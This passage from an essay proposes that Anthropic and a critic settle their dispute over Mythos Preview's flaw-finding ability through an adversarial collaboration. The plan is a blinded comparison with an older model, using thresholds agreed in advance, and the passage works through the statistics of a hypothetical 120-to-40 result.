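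In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design the test together and say beforehand what each would concede. This still involves the kind of social agreement Collins found in physics, but the parties reach it before they know whom the result will favor. Garwin's campaign, by contrast, separated good detectors from bad ones after everyone knew their results.

This method could be used in the unresolved argument over how well Mythos Preview finds flaws. Anthropic and a critic such as AISLE could run the missing comparison, giving Mythos Preview and an older model equal budgets to search ten software projects that neither company has scanned. Reviewers would check the reported flaws without knowing which model found them. The two companies might agree beforehand that finding three times as many distinct flaws as the older model would support the claim that Mythos Preview is a leap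 in capability, and that finding fewer than 1.5 times as many would count against it.

If the older model found 40 flaws and the new one found 120, the ratio would be 3. Assuming the finds were independent, the 95% interval would be roughly 2.1 to 4.3. The critic would have to give up the claim that the models were about equally good, but Anthropic could not yet say that the true advantage was at least threefold. If that question still mattered to them, both sides could work out how many more projects to scan to settle it.
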